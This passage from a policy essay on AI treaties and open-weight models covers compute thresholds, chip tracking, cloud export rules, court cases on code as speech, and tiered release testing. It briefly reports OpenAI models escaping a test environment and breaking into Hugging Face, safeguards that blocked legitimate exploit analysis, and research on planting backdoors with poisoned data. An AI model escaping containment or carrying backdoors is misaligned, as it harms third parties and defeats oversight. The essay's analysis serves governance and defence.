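| 16-bit, 40% utilisation | 18 days | 6 months | 5 years |
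| 8-bit, 40% utilisation | 9 days | 3 months | 2.5 years |
| 8-bit, 50% utilisation | 7 days | 10 weeks | 2 years |

The training times for 10²⁴ FLOP support the authors' case, because few groups would run half a million dollars' worth of chips for two to five years to train a single model that would probably be out of date by the end. The authors accept that a group could reach 10²² FLOP on undeclared chips, but they consider models trained with that much compute harmless with the methods of 2025.

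The draft's limit of 10²³ FLOP is harder to enforce. It applies to further training of older models, including every open-weight model published before the agreement. A group could break it in ten weeks to six months, using chips it was allowed to keep without telling anyone.

The ten-person group from the previous section would need far less than that. Its fine-tuning job took 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which 16 H100s could finish in about 24 minutes and one H100 in a little over six hours. Under the MIRI draft, the group could therefore adapt any published model it already had without reporting the work, though it could not train a leading model from scratch.

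By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and had published the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't feasible to stop people using these models, only to stop them making large modifications. The date of an agreement therefore matters a great deal. If their draft agreement had come into force when they published it, Z.ai would probably never have been allowed to train GLM-5.3. An agreement signed today would leave GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with everyone who had downloaded them.

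Whether chip controls reach every developer that matters depends on the danger in question. If the danger is a future model far beyond today's, the developers that matter are those able to carry out enormous training runs, which take thousands of chips, and a ten-person group matters little. Such a group matters very much if the danger is someone using a published model to attack a hospital's network, and chip limits barely affect the group. MIRI wrote its draft for the first danger. MIRI says that once a model can cause catastrophic harm simply by being used, governments would have to control use as well as training, which would take more invasive measures.

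### Finding the chips

Under the draft, governments would have 120 days to find every cluster above the limit and bring it into a declared facility. Each government would give the treaty's technical body a register listing the location, type and quantity of the chips, with serial numbers where available, and update it at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and approval. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors had certified their destruction. Companies could keep ownership of their chips, and large data centres could stay where they were. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move them into a larger centre and use them remotely.

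New chips would be easier to track than older ones, because inspectors could follow them from the factory to the data centre, while older chips are already scattered around the world. Some other proposals would track only new production, on the grounds that it will soon far exceed the existing stock. Scher and colleagues reject this because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total.

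The authors acknowledge that smaller clusters are much harder to find. Data centres with 100,000 chips are difficult to hide because of their size and power use, and intelligence agencies could probably find those with 10,000. The authors are unsure about clusters of 1,000 chips and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. A government could still require owners to report their chips, examine sales records and interview the technicians who build data centres. But a cluster of 20 or 30 chips is over the limit and would fit in an ordinary office.

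Someone could also assemble an illegal cluster from chips bought separately. The draft asks governments only for "reasonable efforts" to watch sales, on the expectation that few loose chips will remain after the initial count. To stop people from splitting up a large cluster, it counts chips in different places as a single cluster if they work on the same task or are connected by a fast enough network. That rule would help a prosecutor, but only after someone had noticed that the chips were linked.

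As chips improve, it will also take fewer of them to exceed the limit. Nvidia's B200 is more than twice as fast as the earlier H100, so a standard server with eight B200s would already be over it. The rule therefore becomes stricter without amendment, but more small firms and universities would have to declare their equipment.

### Checking what the chips do

Once inspectors have found a data centre, they need to know whether its chips are training a new model or running an existing one. The draft would let people keep using existing models, so inspectors could not order the owners to switch everything off.

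Inspectors could make it hard to train a large model across many chips by allowing only slow cables between them. With the techniques of 2025, training required chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model did, so chips on slow cables could still answer customers' questions. Inspectors could also measure power use, heat and network traffic, or install tamper-proof cameras.

Inspectors can also check an operator's declaration of what its chips have done by rerunning a sample of the work to see if they get the same result. If the operator had secretly used the chips for something else, the declared work should not account for all the computing the chips did.

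Chips might eventually be able to report what they are being used for. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that developing such a mechanism well enough to resist a capable state would take two to five years, and they knew of no significant progress since. Until such a mechanism is ready, they would rely on inspectors at the site. If the inspectors could not tell what the chips were being used for, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

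Two technical reports from 2025 examine this kind of checking. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. A state that defeated one layer would still have to get past the others. But many of the devices do not exist yet, and those that do need much more testing. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, assumes that a state will make an extensive secret effort to cheat and that the others must catch it quickly. It still concludes that states could verify several kinds of agreement, some of them after one or two years of focused preparation.

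Both reports are mainly about large-scale AI, and Baker and colleagues limit theirs to work involving thousands of advanced chips. That focus makes sense for a treaty between rivals, because the United States and China would each worry most about a hidden programme in the other country. A government can forge records, silence employees and build a secret data centre, so the other side needs several layers of checks to be confident that it is complying.

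A small group can do none of those things, but it also has no declared facility where inspectors could attach a device. The methods let inspectors closely monitor chips they already know about, but the difficulty with a small group is finding its chips. A treaty would have to leave that search to national police and to the companies that rent out computing power.

### Customers who rent

Most small developers rent chips, which helps the case for control. A group that rents eight chips is using part of a large data centre that inspectors would already be monitoring under the MIRI draft. The exemption for small clusters helps only people who own their hardware.

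The company that rents out the chips also has records of how many each customer used and for how long, which limit how large a training run on those chips could have been. Eight H100s running for 30 days can complete at most about 2 × 10²² operations in 16-bit arithmetic, and more realistically 8 × 10²¹. The company can calculate this limit from the bill without looking at the customer's data.

A customer could get around such a limit by training a model for a week with one cloud company, saving the result and continuing with another, so that neither saw a large run. Banks face a similar problem when criminals split a large payment into small ones. Cloud companies would need to do much the same as banks, which verify who their customers are and who owns them, and report suspicious patterns to an authority that can combine the reports.

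The United States recently introduced customer checks of this kind through an export rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. The rule comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that controls exports. Because of a presidential order, the rule calls AI "Super Intelligence" throughout, but the term there does not mean superintelligence in MIRI's sense.

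The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, and BIS issued it because Chinese companies could rent chips they were not allowed to buy. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced American chips. Data centres there could sell computing time to customers in China.

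Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies covered by the rule. A company is covered if it or its parent has its headquarters in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. BIS decides each application individually. If a data centre takes on such a customer after it has received the chips, its owner or operator must apply for a licence. Centres that were already serving these customers have 90 days to get one or risk losing access to future exports. Computing for commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, is exempt.

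BIS also introduced a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it thinks buyers are more likely to pass them on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they meet reporting requirements.

Suppliers must ask whether a foreign data centre's customers come under the restrictions, and a refusal to answer is a warning sign, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) points out that a Chinese company might also rent through an intermediary, so suppliers and data centres may need to investigate their customers' customers. Many existing contracts give them no right to that information.

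The rule shows that a government can influence private data centres abroad without a treaty, as long as they need its country's chips. But the rule may be vulnerable in court. BIS had previously advised that selling computing power was not an export, because the seller sends the customer no goods, software or technology. It had also supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS now maintains that its rules have prohibited the practice since 2023. A data centre that challenged the rule would presumably quote the earlier advice.

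The threshold is also high. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives it as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in each number. An H100 scores 989 × 16 = 15,824, so the threshold is equal to

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 H100s

or about 47 times the MIRI limit. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, 758 H100s would complete 10²⁴ FLOP in about 39 days. They could match Epoch's estimate for the training of Kimi K2.5 in a little over seven months. A Chinese laboratory could therefore still train a strong model on rented American chips without exceeding the threshold, though it would fall behind competitors with more computing.

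The rule would change almost nothing for the ten-person group, which would rent perhaps a hundredth of the threshold amount. The checks also cover where a customer has its headquarters and who owns it, but the danger from a small group depends on what it plans to do. A treaty could require cloud companies to identify every customer, even one renting a single chip. That would help the police trace a group after an attack, but it would do less to prevent one, because the cloud company would still have trouble telling a gang's work from a security firm's. A group could also avoid the checks by buying a few chips.

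The same rule removed an American export control on model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The control was part of a Biden administration framework that the government had never enforced. American export policy on AI now focuses even more on hardware.

### Why the draft also restricts research

Limits on chips become weaker as training becomes more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of 27 in three years. Sixteen chips could then do in about ten weeks what would take them five years today, and the limit would have to drop from 16 chips to less than one to have the same effect.

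The draft allows the head of the technical body to lower the thresholds immediately, but the change lasts only 30 days unless the United States and China agree to keep it. Lowering the thresholds also can't solve the problem indefinitely. The paper acknowledges that if the trend continued, widespread consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. It says that monitoring those computers would probably be impossible and that trying to would be morally undesirable.

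The draft would slow the trend itself by restricting research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as work on better AI chips and on ways to train models outside monitored facilities. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or robotics, could continue. An international office would decide which restricted research to ban outright and which to allow under monitoring. Members could not fund, host, teach or publish the banned work. In one example, a company in one country has an employee in a second who operates chips in a third. All three governments would have to act, which would close one of the gaps that a cross-border group could otherwise use.

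To check compliance, each country would set up an agency to keep in touch with researchers and punish violations. American and Chinese officials could interview people who had worked on restricted subjects and track where they were employed. The authors think this is manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Their view assumes that people do the research. In August 2025, they judged that existing models didn't obviously seem able to advance it much by themselves, but that judgement is now more than a year old. If models can do a large part of the research, tracking people will reveal less about compliance.

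The paper itself calls restrictions on research controversial and "normally a bad idea". It also accepts that governments could abuse the power to monitor researchers, but argues that superintelligence in the hands of a few people would be a far greater threat to freedom. That reply is strong if superintelligence is close, but someone who expects slower progress would see a large and certain loss of scientific freedom in exchange for protection against something that may not happen for decades.

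It is also doubtful that the restrictions would work. One precedent cited for them is American controls on cryptography, which treated encryption as a military export until 1996. But in 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released the encryption program PGP, and copies soon spread abroad. Federal investigators spent about three years on the case and then dropped it without charges. The nuclear precedent has a similar weakness. In 1979 the US government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, and abandoned the case after similar information appeared elsewhere.

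The 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed to avoid certain dangerous experiments with DNA, may be a better precedent. Most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs, so a ban on funding and publication would probably slow the field considerably. It would be less effective against a company that kept its discoveries secret, or a small team testing ideas on a few chips.

So the MIRI draft has to control ideas as well as chips to remain effective for more than a few years. A training method can spread even more easily than weights, because it may fit in a short paper.

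## The case that published models are beyond a treaty's reach and should stay free

Opponents of restrictions on open-weight models make two claims. The practical claim is that nobody can enforce a ban on files that anyone can copy. The moral claim is that governments should leave the models alone even if a ban would work, because open models spread power and strict controls would concentrate it. A person can accept one claim and reject the other, so each needs its own evidence.

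### A ban that only the law-abiding would obey

The technology reporter Tony Peng writes, "Once weights are published, they are shared globally in minutes" (quoted in MacCarthy, 2026, *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*). He expects an American ban to stop only legitimate American companies and researchers, while bad actors abroad would still download the model.

He is right about the speed if the model is small. Over a connection of one gigabit a second, a model with 30 billion parameters at one byte each downloads in four minutes:

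(30 × 10⁹ bytes × 8 bits) ÷ 10⁹ bits a second = 240 seconds

The largest Qwen 3.8-Max would take more than five hours to download. But many people can download a model at the same time, and a court is unlikely to order its removal within an afternoon.

A state that bans open weights must also find a way to keep its citizens from reaching models published in countries that allow them. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, made this point in *Geopolitical Considerations*, part of its 2024 report on open weights. The agency warned that the internet could break up into separate national networks as a result.

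Something similar has already happened with guns. In 2013 the Texas company Defense Distributed published files for the Liberator, a plastic pistol that anyone with a 3D printer could make. Within days the State Department told the company to take the files down, but people had already downloaded them about 100,000 times, and other websites soon offered copies.

### Why defenders want weights to stay free

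Technology companies made their case in an open letter dated 24 July 2026, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which Microsoft hosts on its website. They wrote to American policymakers about American law, but most of their arguments would apply equally to a treaty. They argue that open weights let start-ups, universities and public bodies use advanced AI without training a model from scratch or paying the leading laboratories' prices for every task. They add that customers can keep their data on their own machines and avoid depending on one supplier, and that competition among many developers lowers prices and spreads the gains from AI more widely.

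The companies admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of them and altered versions are hard to trace. But they argue that closed models can also fail, or be compromised by an attacker, in ways that outsiders cannot see. If everyone relies on a few closed models, one failure could affect many people. With open weights, independent researchers can look for flaws, and network defenders can use models about as capable as the attackers'. The letter therefore asks policymakers to avoid premature restrictions and respond to demonstrated harms.

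An incident that month gave some support to the argument about defence. OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's Claude models, the safeguards blocked much of the work because they treated analysing an exploit the same as launching one. The staff turned to a version of Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 that Nvidia had compressed, according to Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026). Yacine Jernite, Hugging Face's head of machine learning, said GLM-5.2 had helped contain the attack "very quickly", as reported in Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*. Anthropic could avoid blocking such work again by giving security teams a version with fewer safeguards, but Hugging Face needed help at once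 and could use GLM-5.2 without asking permission.

Brookings, a think tank that did not sign the letter, also argues that if a handful of closed-model companies dominate American AI, they may gain so much influence over regulators that the rules keep out new competitors.

Poorer countries have reasons to want open weights. Few could pay to train a leading model, so without published weights they would have to buy access from foreign companies, which could raise prices or cut them off. NTIA expected open American models to help developing countries take part in international research and build their own AI industries. These countries would have to be persuaded to join a treaty. The NPT offered its non-nuclear members help with peaceful nuclear technology in return for giving up weapons. An AI treaty that banned open weights and offered nothing in return would require poorer states to give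 up their cheapest source of advanced AI.

### Who signed the letter and what they stand to gain

The letter first appeared with 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*. The list later grew to more than 250 names, including Amazon, Google and OpenAI but not Anthropic.

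Many of the signatories would profit from what they recommend. Nvidia sells more chips if thousands of companies run their own models. Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent out the computers that many of those companies would use. Mistral publishes models, Hugging Face hosts them, and the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator own shares in start-ups that would otherwise have to buy access to closed models. The letter also defends distillation as a legitimate technique, which suits any company that trains its models on a competitor's outputs. A few signatories, such as the non-profit research group EleutherAI, have less obvious commercial motives.

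Two days earlier, more than 200 start-ups had written separately to the US commerce secretary and the president's science adviser, under the name Little Tech Association, to oppose a ban on foreign open-weight models. They argued that a ban would weaken American start-ups and give the largest AI companies a monopoly, according to The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI*.

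Developers of closed models have an interest in restricting open ones, because free competitors take their customers. In July, Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, cited an Axios report in which a source close to the Trump administration said that leading AI laboratories or their allies were lobbying for a ban on open-weight models. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said he had taken no part in any such talks. Both sides have money at stake, so their motives are of little help in judging who is right.

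### How American export law treats published weights

Supporters of open weights can point to a long-standing rule in American export law. Most export controls stop applying to information once it is "published", meaning that the public can obtain it and pass it on without restriction. One odd result is that a company may need a licence to send secret technology to one foreign laboratory, but not to post the same technology online for the whole world.

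The Biden administration kept to this rule in January 2025, when it introduced the first American export control on model weights. The AI Diffusion Rule required a licence to export to most countries the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. The text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) shows that it also applied to some weights produced abroad, if the developer had trained them on advanced chips subject to American export rules.

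The export controls exempted open-weight models, however much computing had gone into them. They also exempted closed models less capable than the best open-weight one, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Nobody would gain much by stealing or smuggling a closed model if a better one was free to download. The second exemption would have covered more closed models as open-weight models improved.

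BIS, which wrote the rule, said the economic and social benefits of letting developers publish weights without a licence currently outweighed the risks. BIS gave up little control by exempting them at the time, because Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, one of the strongest open-weight models then available, had taken about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, well below the rule's threshold.

In May 2025 the Trump administration announced it would rescind the framework and told officials not to enforce it. The remote-access rule of November 2026 formally ended the control on weights.

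Two very different administrations left published weights alone, which supports the case for openness. But BIS weighed costs and benefits as they stood in January 2025, and by writing "currently" it left itself free to change its mind. The general rule on published information also has exceptions. In the 1990s, encryption software posted online remained under export control, although the same code printed in a book did not. Since 2020 the government has also controlled the online posting of files ready for 3D-printing a gun. Officials could add dangerous model weights to these exceptions, unless the courts found that the Constitution protects their publication.

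### What the courts have said about publishing code

The First Amendment to the US constitution prevents the government from restricting freedom of speech. American courts have accepted since the 1950s that a treaty cannot override the constitution. If publishing weights counts as protected speech, the United States could not validly promise other countries to ban it.

The argument that code is speech comes mainly from disputes over encryption. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish an encryption program, but export rules required him to get a licence first. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled for him in Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice, holding that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, was a normal way for cryptographers to express their ideas. The judges gave no opinion on object code, the version that a computer runs. Although the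 ruling is the best-known precedent for defenders of open models, it is not binding on any court, because the appeals court withdrew it to rehear the case. The government then relaxed its rules, and the rehearing never took place.

Another appeals court went further in Junger v. Daley in 2000. It compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate, and held that the First Amendment protects all source code. It sent the case back for a lower court to decide whether the encryption rules were lawful under intermediate scrutiny, a test that allows the government to restrict speech if it has an important reason and restricts no more speech than it needs to.

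In Universal City Studios v. Corley (2001), a case about a program that removed the copy protection from DVDs, a court applied that test and ruled for the government. The court accepted that source code and object code can both be speech, because programmers can communicate through them, but it upheld the law against distributing the program because the law was aimed at what the program did.

The most recent case concerns files for printing guns. After a 2018 settlement ended Defense Distributed's dispute with the federal government, New Jersey made it a crime to give such files to anyone in the state without a manufacturer's licence (*Is Code Protected Speech?*, 2026). The company and a gun-rights group sued and lost in February 2026. Judge Krause wrote for the appeals court in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026) that the First Amendment can cover code, but not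 "purely functional code". To decide whether it covers particular code, judges must consider the code's technical form, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what it is for and what, if anything, it expresses.

Krause also rejected the comparison between code and music, because code, once written, can carry out a task and a score cannot. Krause considered code closer to a navigational chart, which courts have treated as a tool even though it contains information.

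The Third Circuit did not decide whether gun files are speech, because Defense Distributed had listed many types of file without explaining what each one did or expressed, and had turned down a chance to add those details. The court refused a rehearing in April, according to *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions* (Knapp, 2026). In August Defense Distributed (2026) petitioned the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers code that communicates something "without more".

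None of these cases involved model weights, and their reasoning fits weights poorly. Bernstein wrote his program himself, and other cryptographers could read it and criticise his ideas. Weights come from an automatic training process, and nobody can read trillions of numbers as an argument. Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that weights function mainly as instructions for a machine. Under Krause's test, a company that published weights for customers to run would probably struggle to show that it was expressing anything.

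A researcher might have a stronger free-speech claim. Some scientists study weights to learn how models work, and publishing a small model alongside a paper could be part of a scientific exchange. A court could also find that a broad ban restricted too much research, even if it accepted a narrow ban on models with a proven ability to cause harm. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who wants courts to recognise the creation and use of advanced AI as protected expression, thinks his side needs more than the argument that "code is speech", according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #5*.

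The US constitution would also do little to protect the leading publishers of open-weight models, because most of them are in China. If Beijing agreed in a treaty to stop Moonshot from publishing a model, the company could not appeal to the First Amendment. An American who had already obtained the weights could try to claim a First Amendment right to post them.

### Whether a treaty could prevent release

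The practical claim is strong for models that are already public, but governments could still prevent a release, which is one company's decision. In mid-July 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3 and said that it would publish the weights on 27 July. For more than a week the Chinese government knew which company had the weights and when they would come out, and an order to that company would have been enough to delay publication.

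Defenders reply that weights kept secret can still leak. In 2023 someone leaked the weights of Meta's first Llama model about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. Defenders also point out that stopping one company achieves little if another publishes an equally good model a few months later. The leak is a reason for better security, since it happened only after Meta had sent the weights to many people outside the company. The second reply is more serious, but it is strongest against a ban by a single country. If the United States restricts its developers and China doesn't, Americans can download Chinese models. An agreement that included both countries would leave far fewer places for the next strong model to come from.

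MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argues that a ban can be useful even if some people evade it. Many countries restrict guns and are safer for it, he says, despite the objection that only outlaws would then have them. He calls a general ban on open-weight models a terrible idea. He wants developers to test them as they would closed ones, and would ban only those that fail. Most people get weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run the models on a cloud company's servers, and American law applies to both. A banned model would still circulate illegally, but ordinary companies and users would avoid it.

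The difference between guns and weights favours the defenders. Someone has to manufacture and deliver each gun, so every seizure leaves one fewer in circulation, whereas deleting one copy of a model doesn't affect the others. MacCarthy's other examples, copyright infringement and child abuse images, are better comparisons because they also involve files that are easy to copy. Enforcement has not eliminated either, but it has made both harder to find and riskier to share.

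Making models harder to find prevents some harms better than others. Many people commit fraud, so if half of all would-be fraudsters gave up because they could not easily find a suitable model, there would probably be much less of it. But a biological attack might need only one capable and determined group, which would be among the last to give up. Supporters of open release add that security teams like Hugging Face's are among the people most likely to obey a ban, so a ban could weaken defence more than attack. This is their best answer to the gun analogy, but it has less force if the ban covers few models and security teams can get comparable ones by other means.

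Very large models also need hardware that most people don't own. At one byte per parameter, Qwen 3.8-Max would fill the memory of thirty 80-gigabyte H100s, which a small group would normally have to rent. The practical claim is therefore strongest for small models that run on a laptop or a single server. Those models have so far been less capable, although each generation does more than the last.

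### Power and outside scrutiny

Open weights spread some kinds of power more than others. A start-up with a copy of Kimi K3 can keep using it whatever Moonshot does next, but it cannot make Moonshot publish a successor, and it will probably rent computers from one of the companies that signed the letter. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, has argued that open-weight models are no "panacea" for democratisation or accountability, according to Fordham Law News' *Prof. Chinmayi Sharma Argues Open-Weight AI Models Aren't the Solution*. Defenders don't need open weights to be a panacea, because being able to leave a supplier limits that supplier's power even when the alternatives are imperfect.

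The argument from scrutiny relies heavily on a comparison with open-source software, where outsiders find a mistake, the maintainers fix it and users install the update. Researchers can find flaws in open-weight models too, but they can't read the weights as a programmer reads source code, and an attacker can keep using the flawed version. Outside scrutiny therefore protects honest users much better than it protects an attacker's victims.

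Developers could allow scrutiny without publishing everything. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2025), in *Unbundling AI Openness*, treat openness as a matter of degree. A developer might, for instance, let selected researchers examine the weights on its own computers. Defenders of open release would object that a company can withdraw access from researchers who embarrass it. A treaty could address this by giving independent researchers a legal right of access, although somebody would still have to decide who qualified.

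Regulation can also strengthen the companies it is meant to restrain. If every model needed a million-dollar safety test before release, OpenAI could easily afford it, but a ten-person start-up might have to close. An exemption for small models would spare most start-ups, but the cost would still fall on a new company large enough to compete with the leaders.

### What enforcement against small groups would require

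The objection from surveillance is strongest when a treaty tries to reach everyone who has a copy of a model. Suppose a government wants to stop ten people from fine-tuning a model it has banned. They can get the weights from a friend on an external disk or through an encrypted transfer, and do the work on their own computers. To catch them reliably, the government would have to inspect private storage devices, weaken encryption or require personal computers to report what they were doing. Each measure would apply to millions of people who had never touched the model, and an authoritarian government could use the same powers against journalists and political opponents. Even the MIRI draft opposes monitoring consumer computers.

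Supporters of a treaty can reply that they don't need to go this far. Checking a few dozen large developers before they publish would involve no surveillance of private individuals, and removing a banned model from a public platform would involve little. Defenders of open release answer that governments tend to extend their powers when the first version of a rule fails, and that the spread of copies guarantees some failures. This fear is reasonable, and a treaty could address it by prohibiting its members from searching private devices for model weights. But anyone who already had a copy could then keep using and altering it in private.

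## The case for rules on the largest releases and better defences against the rest

A treaty can bind the few companies that publish the strongest models without regulating private devices. Supporters of this middle view accept that nobody can recall a published model or watch everyone who fine-tunes one. They would set conditions for releases near the frontier (the best models of the day) and let smaller groups work freely. Those groups may eventually produce something dangerous too, so governments would use the time before then to make society harder to attack.

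Each company now sets its own conditions for releasing a model. In 2025 Anthropic judged that its closed model Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping people make biological or other weapons of mass destruction. DeepSeek updated its open-weight model R1 that May, and by July the new version scored higher than Opus 4 on a general index of ability. Özcan and colleagues use these two models to show that one company can treat an ability as too risky to publish while another releases a similar one openly. They note that the index and Anthropic's tests measured different things.

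### How a tiered release would work

Özcan and colleagues want developers to show that a model is safe before releasing it, with stricter conditions for more dangerous models. Testers would start with specific threats, such as a user who wants help with a pathogen or an attack on a power grid. Government institutes like AISI would develop the tests and risk thresholds with specialists in each field. A developer could then present a "safety case", which sets out precise claims about the model, the evidence for them and the reasoning that connects the two.

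The result would determine who gets access.

| Finding | Access |
|---|---|
| Risk below the agreed threshold | Anyone can download the weights |
| Risk above the threshold, but a clear benefit to science | Vetted researchers can download the weights if they meet security standards |
| Useful for research, but too risky to hand out copies | Researchers can use the model in a "sandbox", a closed environment that never gives them the weights |
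| No safe form of access | No release |

The precedent for vetted downloads comes from medical research. UK Biobank, for example, lets approved scientists work with its volunteers' health data. Özcan and colleagues give no numerical thresholds and don't say exactly what separates a model for vetted download from one for the sandbox, so the third row of the table is an interpretation.

They also do not specify who makes the final decision. In their scheme, safety institutes write the standards, developers apply them and governments enforce them. A treaty would have to name a decision-maker. The simplest choice is a licensing office in the developer's own country, which would fit the way states already implement the Chemical Weapons Convention. However, a government might be lenient with a company it regards as a national champion.

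Suppose a laboratory finishes a model that can turn a published security fix into a working attack, as GLM-5.3 did with Firefox. The testers would first fine-tune a copy to remove its safeguards, because any user could do the same after release. According to *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, OpenAI did this with gpt-oss in 2025. It trained the model to carry out malicious tasks, and released the original after concluding that the altered version was not substantially more dangerous than other available models.

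Withholding a model achieves little if attackers can already download an equally good one. If they can't, the model is above the threshold and the public doesn't get the weights. Security teams would still benefit from it, so the office might let vetted teams download it. But if a hundred teams receive copies, one careless team could leak the model, as Meta found with its first Llama model. A sandbox is the better choice for a model above the threshold, though teams would need advance approval to use it in an emergency.

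The office could revisit its decision, because Özcan and colleagues would ask whether a release is safe "under current conditions". Once software companies could deliver fixes faster, the same model might qualify for open download.

Özcan and colleagues call OpenAI's comparison with existing models a moving target, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If every new model may be slightly more dangerous than the last, a series of releases could lead to a very dangerous model without any of them failing the test. A fixed threshold would prevent this, but it would also keep a company from publishing what its competitors had already released.

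Release rules don't have to discourage openness. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes letting American laboratories cooperate on security without breaking competition law. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation.

### Checking a model by downloading it

Arms control usually depends on inspectors entering places that a state would prefer to keep closed. In June 2026 Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper argued in The Wire China that open-weight models avoid this problem. Anyone can download the weights, so laboratories in Beijing and Washington can test models from either country without having to trust the other side's reports or install special equipment in its data centres.

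Both countries already do some of this work. CAISI has tested DeepSeek's models, and a think tank linked to the Chinese government has evaluated 15 leading open coding models for misuse and other risks. Loke and Casper would start with a joint working group of technical and policy experts instead of a treaty. If that went well, the group could develop shared standards for high-risk open-weight models and perhaps, later, limits on any model's capabilities.

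Hedlin thinks such an agreement would be easier to reach if both countries published models near the frontier, because they would then be making comparable promises. If the United States published none, China might see an American proposal as an excuse to hold back Chinese industry.

Testing a downloaded model shows what it can do at the time, but much less about how the developer trained it. The Manhattan Institute cites research by Anthropic and AISI in which 250 poisoned training documents were enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. The institute says that checking weights for such backdoors is "challenging if not impossible". Testers can also miss ordinary abilities that someone with a better method finds later.

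Timing is a bigger problem. By the time foreign testers have shown that a published model breaks the rules, thousands of people may have copies. Seismographs also detect a nuclear test only after it has happened, but the test doesn't give other people the weapon.

Detecting a breach after the fact can still deter companies that expect to publish again. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro only a few months after Kimi K3, so a government that discovered a breach in the first release could have blocked the second. Deterrence would be much weaker for a company close to bankruptcy, and it would not undo the harm if the first breach caused a catastrophe.

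The most important tests therefore have to come before release. Inspectors would need permission to fine-tune the model and run it without safeguards, preferably on the developer's own machines so that no copy leaves the building. They would need enough computing power and time; Z.ai gave itself two weeks with GLM-5.3. They would also need secret test questions, since a developer could train a model to do badly on questions it had seen. Some of the questions on biology and nuclear weapons would be sensitive, so Özcan and colleagues suggest that safety institutes work on these with security agencies and publish only general guidance.

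The Chinese government is unlikely to let American officials handle unreleased Chinese weights, and the US government would probably be just as reluctant to share American ones. Each government could instead run an agreed set of tests on its own companies' models before release, and the other could repeat them afterwards. If a Chinese institute had found a model harmless and American testers then got it to write exploits within a day, the institute would have to explain why its results were different.

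A digital fingerprint could connect the two stages. Before release, the national institute would run the file of weights through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short code, and register the code with the treaty's secretariat. After release, anyone could repeat the calculation, and a matching code would show that the published file was the one the institute had tested. A large developer that published a file with no registered code would be in breach, and other governments could establish this the same day without arguing about how dangerous the model was. Anthropic already uses hashes in a similar way, to commit itself to the details of security flaws that it can't reveal yet.

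The fingerprint would not show that the institute had tested honestly. It would also change as soon as anyone fine-tuned the model, so the rule would work for a large developer's own releases but not for the many altered versions that follow.

### Using the open-weight lag to prepare

Rules for large developers can delay the spread of a dangerous ability, but probably not forever. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes between controlling the frontier and controlling a fixed level of ability. The cost of building the best model keeps rising, so few companies can afford it, but the cost of matching any particular older model keeps falling. The falling cost is the relevant one for anyone worried about a novice getting a model good enough to attack the power grid.

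Toner compares this to a world where building a nuclear bomb took less uranium every year. Inspectors could start by watching enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She considers permanent control of AI misuse ineffective and dangerous to freedom.

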